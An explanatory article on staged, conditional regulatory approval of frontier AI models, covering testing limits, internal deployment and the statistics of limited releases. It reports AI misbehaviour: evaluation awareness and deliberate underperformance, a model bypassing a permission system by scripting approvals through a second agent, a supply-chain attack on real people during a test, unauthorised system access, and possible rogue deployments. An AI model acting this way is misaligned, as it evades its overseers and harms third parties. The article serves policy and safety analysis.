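# Conditional and staged deployment authorization for frontier AI models

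## Frontier models, release and approval by a regulator

Conditional and staged deployment authorization is a proposed way of regulating the most capable AI models. A company would need a regulator's permission before releasing such a model. The regulator might first allow release to a small group of users, or release of a version with some abilities withheld, and later allow more users and uses if the early results were good. The authorization is staged because the regulator must approve each expansion separately, and conditional because it lasts only while the company keeps to stated limits and duties.

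Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Deploying one means making it available for use, whether by the developer's own staff or by outsiders. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds to the definition that the model *could* have capabilities that threaten public safety. The definition uses "could" because many of the rules the paper proposes have to apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. Most of the difficulties of approving AI models stem from this uncertainty.

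### How developers build and serve a model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. Developers collect and clean a large body of text, images and other data, then begin pre-training, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

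Pre-training produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular use. Developers then refine it. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they reward the outputs they want and penalise the rest, relying on human judges or, in mathematics and programming, on automatic checks. Refinement also includes safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

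*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for an American AI regulator, points out that a model's finished weights amount to a single computer file. Anyone who obtains that file can use the model as fully as the company that trained it, without having paid for the training. Most leading companies therefore keep the weights on servers they control. Customers reach the model through a website, an app, or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall an open-weight model of this kind after its release.

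Customers rarely use a bare model. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. Developers also build scaffolding, which is software around a model that lets it plan, keep notes, use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Good scaffolding can make a model much more capable without changing its weights.

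A developer can release the same model weights as separate products with different safeguards and access. The AI company Anthropic did this in June 2026 with two products that share one underlying model, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for risky requests. When they detect one, for example about cybersecurity or biology, an older and weaker model answers instead. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the successors released in November, with Mythos open only to organisations that apply and pass verification.

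A regulator would have to decide whether to approve a model's weights or the products built on them. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, regard this as one of the main obstacles to copying drug regulation. A drug is the same molecule in every pharmacy, so reports from thousands of patients are evidence about the same product, but firms that adapt an AI model can alter both its abilities and its risks through fine-tuning or new scaffolding. Approving the weights would therefore establish little about the safety of any product built on them. If the regulator approved a product instead, it would have to decide which later changes to a filter or a tool were large enough to need a fresh approval.

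### Testing before release

Developers test their models before release mainly through evaluations and red-teaming. An evaluation is a systematic assessment of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with scores that allow comparison between models. Others test for specific dangers, such as whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. Red-teaming is less standardised. A group of people, often specialists in the relevant field, attack the model to find ways to make it fail or misbehave. Because their tasks are not fixed in advance, as they are in a benchmark, they can change their approach as they learn how the model reacts.

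The testing of Fable 5 gives an idea of the scale. Quartz (2026) reported that, by Anthropic's account, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other outside organisations spent thousands of hours red-teaming the two models before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards across the board. More than 1,000 hours of work in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find, did not turn one up either. However, according to the same announcement, the UK institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial testing window.

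A red team may find nothing because it lacked time, access or the right idea. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which results varied with the team's make-up, its instructions and the number of rounds of attack. Benchmark scores can overstate a model's ability if the test questions appeared in its training data. Models have also deliberately underperformed in experiments, and they increasingly behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. Either behavior can hide a dangerous ability entirely.

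Developers usually publish their test results in a document called a system card, and they usually also decide whether to release the model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced in a system card that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class, generally available, because its capabilities had increased so much. The company presented this as its own decision. Another company with the same test results might have decided differently. Bengio and colleagues observe that at the end of 2025 no established mechanism existed for checking a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before a release.

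### Approval regulation and its neighbours

Approval regulation would supply such a check. Carpenter and Ezell use a definition in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may proceed. The duty to test and the power to veto strengthen each other. A firm that needs approval will test in the way the regulator wants, and will test more than it otherwise would, because the regulator's standard is likely to be higher than its own. A firm with more products on the way also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. Most of the cost of such a system comes from the experiments rather than the final decision.

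The two standard examples are the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An aircraft maker brings a design to the FAA, and the two work out a set of tests that together would show the aircraft to be safe. The maker runs the tests on prototypes, on the ground and in the air. Once the FAA has verified the results, the maker may produce and sell aircraft of that design. The FDA approves medicines in a similar way, based on laboratory studies and then trials in patients. Both agencies keep their authority after approval. In 2024, according to *Certified Safe*, the FAA grounded every Boeing 737-9 MAX until inspectors could examine the aircraft.

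People in the AI debate often call approval regulation "licensing", which causes confusion because a licence ordinarily goes to a company and allows it to carry on a line of business. The framework that US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put forward in 2023 is closer to this ordinary sense. A developer would hold its licence on condition that it maintained programmes for risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting. A company could meet these conditions and still release a model that no official had ruled on. Approval regulation applies to the product, so even a firm with an excellent record must make its case for each new one.

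Notification requirements are less demanding than approval requirements. A 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of the largest models to report certain test results to the government, but this duty did not give officials a veto over release. The European Union's AI Act takes an intermediate approach to high-risk uses of AI, requiring an assessment before release of whether a system conforms to set standards. Carpenter and Ezell also distinguish this assessment from approval regulation, although it too controls entry to the market.

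Under a liability system, a company can release a model without prior approval, and those it harms may sue. For some products, the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful enough, and critics of AI licensing have argued that the same could be true for AI. But harm from an AI model can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the developer, the firm that built the application, the firm that put it to use and the user. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it remains uncertain whether existing liability law can handle these problems. In a catastrophe, paying damages afterwards would also not undo the harm.

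A country can use more than one of these instruments. Drug makers in the United States face approval, inspection and lawsuits together, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that a case for one instrument does not in itself count against another.

### The burden of proof

These regimes differ most in how they treat a product when nobody knows whether it is safe. Under liability, or under a regulator that can only punish breaches, the product stays on sale until someone shows that it has done harm or broken a rule. Approval regulation puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show to the regulator's satisfaction that the product is safe enough before it goes on the market. If the evidence is missing or weak, the regulator refuses approval.

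American drug law shifted the burden of proving safety to firms after a disaster that *Certified Safe* recounts. In 1937 the firm S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had checked whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic compound found in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress passed an act that required firms to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before they could sell it. The act gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug, which Congress raised to 180 in 1962. If a product may go on sale once the deadline passes, part of the burden shifts back to a regulator that is short of staff.

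There are good reasons to place the burden of proof on AI developers. They know what data went into a model, what went wrong in training and what the internal tests showed, and outsiders mostly do not. Much of the harm from a bad release would also fall on people who neither built nor bought the product. Competition gives developers a motive to hurry, and requiring all of them to provide evidence of safety reduces the advantage of skipping that work.

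It is hard to say what would count as proof. Drug regulators know roughly which harms to look for. Many medicines strain the liver, for example, and decades of research have established how to measure the damage and estimate its likelihood. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anything comparable exists for frontier AI, where some possible harms have never happened and others have not yet been thought of. Testers tend to test for what they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

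A strict burden of proof could amount to a ban, because no developer can show that a model has no dangerous abilities at all. A lax one could become a formality in which the developer runs the customary tests and the regulator approves the results automatically. *Certified Safe* proposes a middle course borrowed from aviation, in which the regulator and developer agree on a written list of requirements and an experiment for each. This makes the burden finite but doesn't address dangers that neither side thought to list, and the paper describes drafting a sufficiently complete list as one of the proposal's hardest problems. The burden would also be heavier for smaller firms, which have fewer people to run and document the tests.

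### One decision before wide use

Even if the list is good and the developer has met every item on it, the regulator must decide from test results before the public has used the model, and some properties of a model come to light only in use. Dangerous abilities can arise without anyone predicting them and can go undetected, which Anderljung and colleagues call the unexpected capabilities problem. Even skilled testers try only a tiny fraction of what millions of users will try. Users also connect the model to tools the testers never had and invent new techniques after approval.

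Bengio and colleagues give examples of problems that tests can miss. In one study, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable models. In another study, models that had done well on benchmarks still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting. In a third, researchers got past safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. None of these failures was a catastrophe, and none proves that tests would miss a more dangerous ability in the same way, but they show that a model can do well on tests and still have significant faults.

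A single decision therefore leaves the regulator with two bad options. If it refuses, the public loses the model's benefits, and the regulator never gets the evidence from real use that might have settled its doubts. If it approves, everyone has access at once, and an undiscovered danger reaches its full scale before anyone notices it. The regulator can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's servers, though some of the harm may already have happened. If the weights are open, withdrawal is no longer possible. Staged authorization is meant to spare the regulator from deciding on test results alone. The regulator first permits a release small enough to limit the damage from a mistake, then uses what people learn from it to make the next decision.

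## What counts as a deployment stage

The regulator can suspend or withdraw a conditional authorization if the developer breaks the limits or duties attached to it. A staged authorization allows deployment in steps, each wider than the last. Moving a model to a wider step requires an expansion decision, in which the regulator reviews what has happened so far.

A regulator could impose conditions without stages by letting a company sell a model to everyone from the first day, provided that the company keeps a biology classifier running and reports serious incidents within three days. A company can also widen access in stages without anyone's permission, which makes the release a phased rollout. The nonprofit Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) recommends that developers try frontier models in limited, experimental settings before they consider full deployment.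 The guidance is voluntary, and the developer decides when the trial has gone well enough.

The difference between conditional and staged authorization matters most when evidence is thin. If a model is already on general sale under conditions, a regulator that grows uneasy about it will usually have to show that the company broke a condition before it can stop the sale. Under a staged authorization, the model stays at its current stage until the developer makes the case for going further, so the developer bears the burden of proof at each step. A timetable that widened access automatically unless the regulator objected would not meet the definition, because the regulator's silence would count as approval, as it did under the American drug law of 1938.

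### The limits of a stage

A regulator can limit a stage in several ways. It can restrict who uses the model, which capabilities they can reach and through what interface. It can restrict which tools the model can use and its autonomy, meaning how long it may work without a person checking. It can also cap the volume of use, name the places where the company may offer the model, and set an end date.

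A tight limit on one aspect of a release can achieve little if the other limits are loose. Fifty approved companies with no cap on requests may use a model more heavily than a million casual users would, and any of them could build it into an app for the public. Without an end date, a developer that earns enough from a narrow release never has to return to the regulator with its results.

Take an invented model, Heron, that is good at programming, biology and finding security flaws. A regulator might authorize it in three stages:

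| Limit | Internal stage | Partner stage | Public stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 300 named employees | 50 vetted organisations | Any customer |
| Capabilities | All | Advanced biology blocked | Advanced biology and cyberattack skills blocked |
| Interface | Company's own software | API with full logging | Website, app and API |
| Tools and autonomy | Runs code on an isolated network; a person approves each action | Runs code and searches the web for up to an hour unsupervised | The same, for up to eight hours |
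| Volume | 1 million requests a week | 10 million requests a week | A cap for each account |
| Place | One country | The same country | That country and two others |
| Duration | Six weeks | Four months | Open-ended, with a yearly review |

Heron's weights stay the same at every stage. Most of the limits loosen from one stage to the next, but fewer capabilities are available because the company knows less about the users. After the four months with partners, the regulator can approve public release, extend the partner stage or order the company to narrow it. If the company later wants to lift the biology block for ordinary customers, it will need another decision from the regulator, even though the users, the interface and the countries would not change.

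The older phrase "staged release" originally meant publishing smaller versions of a model before the largest one, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. Developers now mostly use it to mean giving a finished model to a few users first. The newer practice produces better evidence because it at least tests the model that everyone will eventually get, whereas a larger model may have abilities that its smaller versions lack.

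### Use inside the company

Heron's internal stage has no customers, and some laws would not count it as deployment. Yet developers often use a new model internally for weeks or months before they release it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, revised 2026) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and cites an estimate from early 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues).

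During internal deployment, developers can use a model for riskier work than customers ever will. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how companies give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may be able to read and change the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. It may also help to build its successor, so a fault in it could carry over into later products. Regulators are also less likely to hear about problems, because internal use doesn't produce the user complaints, press coverage and outside testing that occur once a model is on sale.

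Mythos Preview is a real example of the danger. Anthropic tested the model for 24 hours before letting staff use it in tools where it could act by itself. The test missed the most worrying behaviour, which the company found only by monitoring internal use. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model, and admitted that it had not known the level of risk when it first deployed those versions internally. Its monitoring also caught an early version bypassing a permission system by starting a second AI agent and writing a script that pressed the approval key whenever that agent had to ask a person for consent. A small pilot with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents of this kind. A regulator that looked only at the partner stage would have missed the most useful evidence about the model.

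The evaluation group METR looked for similar risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents could not yet make such a deployment highly robust against the companies' countermeasures, but expected this to change within months.

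### What the law means by deployment

Kwon and Casper compared how American and European rules treat internal use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so developers have to publish a transparency report only when they release a model outside the company. Separate provisions in both laws cover internal use, requiring large developers to review their risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company and to send the authorities confidential summaries of internal risks every quarter. Neither law defines "extensively", and officials get the summaries without the test data behind them.

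The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. Its ban on deploying noncompliant models therefore does not apply to a model that stays inside the company. Officials could demand code, training data and weights from any developer the bill covers, but they would first have to learn that the model existed.

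The European Union's AI Act is harder to interpret. It covers AI systems, meaning products built around a model, once a company puts them "into service", which includes supplying a system for its own use. But for general-purpose models, the duties begin when the company places the model "on the market". Pistillo argues that the Act still covers most internal models. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the articles, treats a model as on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. Developers nearly always take this step because staff can do little with a bare model.

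The same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise counts internal use as placing on the market only if it is essential to such a product or service or affects people's rights. Whether a model that does research for its own successor is "essential" to a product remains open. The Commission's reading does not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

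### Where the internal stage should begin

A regulator that wanted to cover internal use would have to define when it starts. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. By that definition, the internal stage ends on the day of public release, even if staff continue to use the model with fewer safeguards and wider access than any customer has. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a model as internally deployed if it carries out privileged tasks, such as AI research, producing training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not the public can also use it. This definition suits a staged scheme better, because the regulator can keep its limits on internal work in force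 after the model is released publicly.

It is still hard to say when deployment starts. Kwon and Casper point out that a model may pass gradually from experiment to daily reliance, with no single moment of deployment. They suggest that duties could begin when the model does consequential work, interacts with sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria track the risk fairly well, but regulators would depend on companies to report honestly. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run the model would be easier to check, though it might cover harmless projects and miss dangerous ones.

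A serious objection to requiring approval at this point is that researchers try out many versions of a model during training, and a permit for each would slow their work, including work on safety. Requiring approval would also make companies hand over some of their most valuable secrets. A lighter rule seems more practical, in which the developer must notify the regulator before a model begins privileged work and the regulator can then impose conditions or stop it. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a new risk report whenever a company internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model, which would fit such a rule.

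Periodic inspection of the whole company could supplement those reports. METR designed its exercise to be repeated regularly whether or not anyone was about to release a model, which avoids having to identify each internal deployment. But the four companies took part voluntarily. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and they could redact their own private information. A regulator would need a legal right of access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on public release.

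### When a changed model is a new model

Developers keep changing their models after release, so an approval has to specify which changes it covers. The EU has a numerical rule for a related problem. According to the Commission, a firm that modifies someone else's model takes on the legal duties of a model provider only when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few current modifications are likely to reach that level, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge reported in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

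The rule spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but it would be a poor test of whether an approved model had become a different one, because a change that takes few resources to make can matter a great deal for safety. Ziosi and colleagues cite research in which adversarial users restored suppressed capabilities through prompting or fine-tuning.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to what a staged scheme needs. Developers must update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially. The code's examples of such changes include access to more tools and an increase in inference compute (the computing power a model uses while working on a task), neither of which changes the model's weights.

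Under a staged authorization, the regulator can assess a new tool by comparing the change with the limits it set, which is simpler than deciding whether the tool makes the system a new model. For example, if the regulator approved a model to run code and search the web, giving it the power to make payments takes it outside its stage.

A new version is harder to classify, because the weights change while every limit may stay the same. Evidence about the old version may no longer apply. Partnership on AI calls for renewed governance when an update significantly expands a model's capabilities. A regulator might accept a repeat of the main tests for a small correction, but send a newly pre-trained model back to a narrow stage even if the company sold it under the old name.

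Small changes can also add up. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, although the company never judged any one change to be material. Comparing each update with the last version the regulator examined, rather than with the previous day's, would reveal the cumulative change. But under both the EU code and the two state laws, developers largely decide for themselves which changes are material. In a staged scheme, that discretion would let a developer make some expansion decisions itself.

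### A model that another company hosts

Many customers reach a frontier model through a company that did not build it. Google, for instance, offers Anthropic's models on its cloud platform, Vertex AI. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how Google checks images there for suspected child sexual abuse material with its own classifier, in addition to Anthropic's filters. For certain models, including Mythos and Fable, Google also keeps prompts and responses for 60 days, regardless of Anthropic's own practice. Customers must follow both companies' rules.

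Resale of this kind need not begin a new stage if the host serves the same approved users and keeps the same limits on capabilities and tools, since only the route to the model has changed. Resale becomes an expansion if the host admits other customers, removes a filter or offers the model in another country. A cap on volume would have to cover all hosts together, or a developer could double its allowance by signing up a second host.

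Some forms of hosting can change the developer's control over a model as well as the route by which users reach it. The law firm Freshfields lists the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, which include offering it through a cloud service and copying it onto a customer's infrastructure. A staged scheme should require a separate expansion decision for copying, because once the weights are on a customer's machines, the developer may be unable to see how people use the model or to switch it off.

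The authorization would also have to make someone responsible for what happens on the host's platform. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the EU guidelines say that a developer keeps its duties for a model that another firm builds into a product, unless the developer has explicitly ruled out distribution in the EU. A regulator could adopt the same rule and require developers to obtain incident reports from every host. Without those reports, the regulator might approve a wider release unaware of problems that only the host had seen.

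## When staging reduces risk, and how much a limited release can show

The case for staged authorization depends on five premises, all of which must hold for the model in question: tests before release miss some dangers, limited use reveals some of those dangers, harm grows with exposure, the company can still stop the release, and the harm avoided outweighs the drawbacks of delay. For instance, if nobody can stop a release, staging it only postpones the harm.

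### The argument as a formula

A model that has passed its tests may still have a serious danger that the tests missed. Let q be the chance of this, and H the harm the danger would do after a full release. If the regulator approves full release at once, the expected harm (the average over many such cases) is q·H.

Now suppose the regulator requires a limited stage first. If the danger exists, the stage reveals it with probability d. By then a share s of the harm has already happened, and stopping the release prevents the rest, so the total is s·H. If the stage reveals nothing, full release follows and the harm reaches H. The expected harm is now:

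q × [d·s·H + (1 − d)·H]

Subtracting this from q·H gives the harm that staging avoids. Staging pays if that amount exceeds C, the cost of the delay in the same units:

q·d·(1 − s)·H > C

With q = 0.1, d = 0.5, s = 0.01 and H = 100, the expected harm is 10 units for immediate release and 5.05 for staged release. Staging is therefore worthwhile if the loss from delay is less than 4.95 units. No one can measure q, the chance of a hidden danger, precisely, but a regulator can calculate how high it must be to justify staging. If the loss from delay is 2 units, staging is worthwhile when q is above about 4%.

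The formula generously assumes that stopping the release always works. If it works only with probability r, the harm avoided is multiplied by r. The formula also ignores false alarms, which would delay a harmless model and add to C. Finally, it treats d and s as independent, although a larger stage usually raises both, because more users find more problems and suffer more harm.

The comparison also assumes that the alternative is immediate full release. If the regulator would otherwise have refused the model, a limited stage raises the expected harm from zero to 5.05, though the benefits may justify that. A regulator that finds it easier to approve a model for a few users than to refuse it could end up approving models it would once have turned down.

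### Why tests leave a hidden danger

Testers may not be able to find the upper limit of a model's abilities. Before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound. The model solved some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, and METR could not set a bound. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of the trend in earlier models and some information from Anthropic. It said a more confident answer would take more time, evaluations and information from the developer.

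Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is a problem that harder tasks do not solve. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

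A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. Anthropic tried to measure how often the suspicion mattered, using tools that read a model's internal activity. Its system card links awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for other recent Claude models. But the forum writer cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, a regulator cannot correct the test results for the model's awareness.

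Models also mistake real situations for simulated ones. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model appears to think the situation is simulated. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, so test results are better grounds for refusing deployment than for approving it.

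Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges some of these limits, stating that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. An outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning models now score too well for the tests to tell them apart. The company also raised its rating of misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

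In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's misalignment assessment (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason will weaken as models become more capable. The reviewers put less trust in the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it redacted nothing.

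In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much better access to private data, again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low. But METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. If a developer and a well-informed outsider can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, a regulator should not set q at zero just because the model passed.

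### What a limited stage can reveal

A limited stage gives the regulator evidence from real work, which lasts longer and varies more than any test. A model is also less likely to mistake real use for a test, although it might still behave differently when its users, tools or freedom change at the next stage. Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows how a limited stage can help. Its worst behaviour appeared in monitored internal use after a 24-hour test had missed it.

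A danger counts towards d only if it occurs during the stage, someone notices it, and the regulator hears of it before the expansion decision. Even if the chance of each step is fairly high, say 80%, 70% and 90%, their product is only about 50%, the value of d in the example above.

A problem can go unnoticed until long after the stage in which it arose has ended. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, in which the company found a fourth incident in August, dating from January. If a four-month stage had begun in January, the regulator would have approved the next stage without knowing about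 that incident. Anthropic also disclosed in its August report that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it revised its rating of chemical and biological risk for the earlier period.

The weakening that AISI describes also affects a stage, because a stage depends on monitoring. Developers typically have one AI agent review another agent's actions and the reasoning text that agent writes while planning them. If that text becomes less informative, d falls even when the number of users and the length of the stage stay the same.

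### What a clean record proves

Suppose a stage ends and nobody has found an incident. The regulator would like to know how common incidents could still be. Let p be the chance that any single use causes one. If uses are independent, the chance of n uses without an incident is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

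Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n uses without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the frequency is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

For an invented stage with 280,000 clean uses, the bound is 3/280,000, or roughly one in 93,000. That sounds reassuring until the company expects a billion uses after full release. At that frequency there would be about 10,700 incidents. The true number may be zero, but the stage cannot exclude 10,700. The chance that such a stage contains any incident at all depends heavily on how rare the incidents are:

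| True frequency | Chance of at least one incident in 280,000 uses | Expected incidents in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Almost 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 94% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 24% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 3% | 100 |

A limited release can therefore reveal common faults but is likely to miss rare ones. If a stage contains 1% of the uses expected after full release and no incidents occur, full release could still produce up to about 300 incidents, however many uses are expected. To lower that bound below one incident, the stage would need three times as many uses as the full release. If one incident could be catastrophic, a stage without incidents cannot establish on its own that full release is safe.

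The rule also assumes that someone notices every incident and that later uses resemble earlier ones. Anthropic's incidents show how much the second assumption matters. The company eventually searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million suspicious ones, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, a rate of about one in 120 million. The rate was one in 47,000 among the original 141,000 transcripts, which came from cybersecurity evaluations where the company thought the model might have reached the internet. All four incidents occurred in evaluations from a single partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. A regulator that saw only transcripts from properly isolated systems could have collected hundreds of millions without an incident and learned very little about what would happen when the isolation failed.

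A clean stage still gives the regulator some evidence of safety. In the worked example, where the chance of a hidden danger was 10% and the stage had a 50% chance of revealing it, a clean result lowers the chance of danger to 5.3%. A second clean stage with the same power would lower it to 2.7%, but only if it covered new users or new kinds of work. Repeating the stage with the same users doing the same work would mostly miss the same dangers.

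### Why vetted users reveal little about misuse

The first users of a staged release are usually organisations that the developer trusts. This keeps s low, but it also excludes most of the people whose behaviour the regulator needs to learn about. Suppose one person in 10,000 would use a model for a serious crime if they could. A million public customers would include about 100 such people. A partner stage with 5,000 users would include 0.5 on average without vetting, and vetting is meant to reduce that number further.

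The few potential misusers who remain in a partner stage have reason to behave, because the company knows who they are and records what they do. A criminal who has found a way past the safeguards would do better to wait for public release than to try it under an employer's name and lose both the account and the method. So one would expect to see no misuse in a partner stage whether the safeguards were excellent or useless. Vulnerable people are also missing from this stage, and use by a software company's engineers will not show how the model treats a lonely teenager or someone in the middle of a psychotic episode.

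For misuse, then, d may be close to zero even in a stage that has a good chance of revealing software faults, harmful errors and agents that exceed their instructions. A regulator could pay outsiders to attack the model throughout the stage, in place of the missing criminals, but they will only try the attacks they think of. Ziosi and colleagues describe the existing frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Releasing the model to a random sample of the public would give a more representative picture, but it would also give some dangerous people early access.

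### Harm that does not wait for full release

Many harms grow roughly in line with use. If a model gives bad medical advice in one conversation out of 50,000, a release to 1% of the eventual users causes about 1% of the harm, so s is small. Other harms need only one user. A person who gets a workable recipe for a pathogen could cause the same outbreak whether or not ten million other people use the model. Keeping the first group small still lowers the chance that such a person is in it. But the regulator gains nothing by discovering the danger through the catastrophe itself, so a limited release gives useful warning of these harms only through near misses and attempts that someone stops in time.

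Stopping a release has limits too. If the developer has published the weights, r is close to zero. Even when the developer can switch the model off, users keep whatever code, instructions or stolen data they already have.

### What delay costs

C is the value that people lose while they wait, which is different from the revenue the developer loses. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts the delay of Mythos among the safety measures that were commercially costly to the company. Mowshowitz accepts that these measures were expensive, but he thinks other considerations forced the company to take several of them. Some of the revenue lost to a delay reflects real benefits to customers, but some would only have moved from a competitor, and society loses little when that part arrives late.

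Delaying a release can mean a serious loss to users. A capable model may help a researcher find a treatment or a small firm do work it could not afford to buy, and the people who go without that help for four months rarely appear in incident reports. A regulator will tend to undercount them, because the press and legislators will blame it far more readily for a disaster it allowed than for a benefit it postponed.

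Defending computer systems is the hardest case for staged release. A model that finds security flaws lets defenders repair software before attackers exploit it, so every week of delay leaves some flaws open. If attackers have nothing comparable, admitting defenders first gives them a head start, and delaying everyone else's access is part of the benefit. If attackers already have a similar model, the delay mostly hurts the defenders who were not admitted. These are likely to be hospitals, town councils and volunteers who maintain free software, since large firms find it easier to get vetted.

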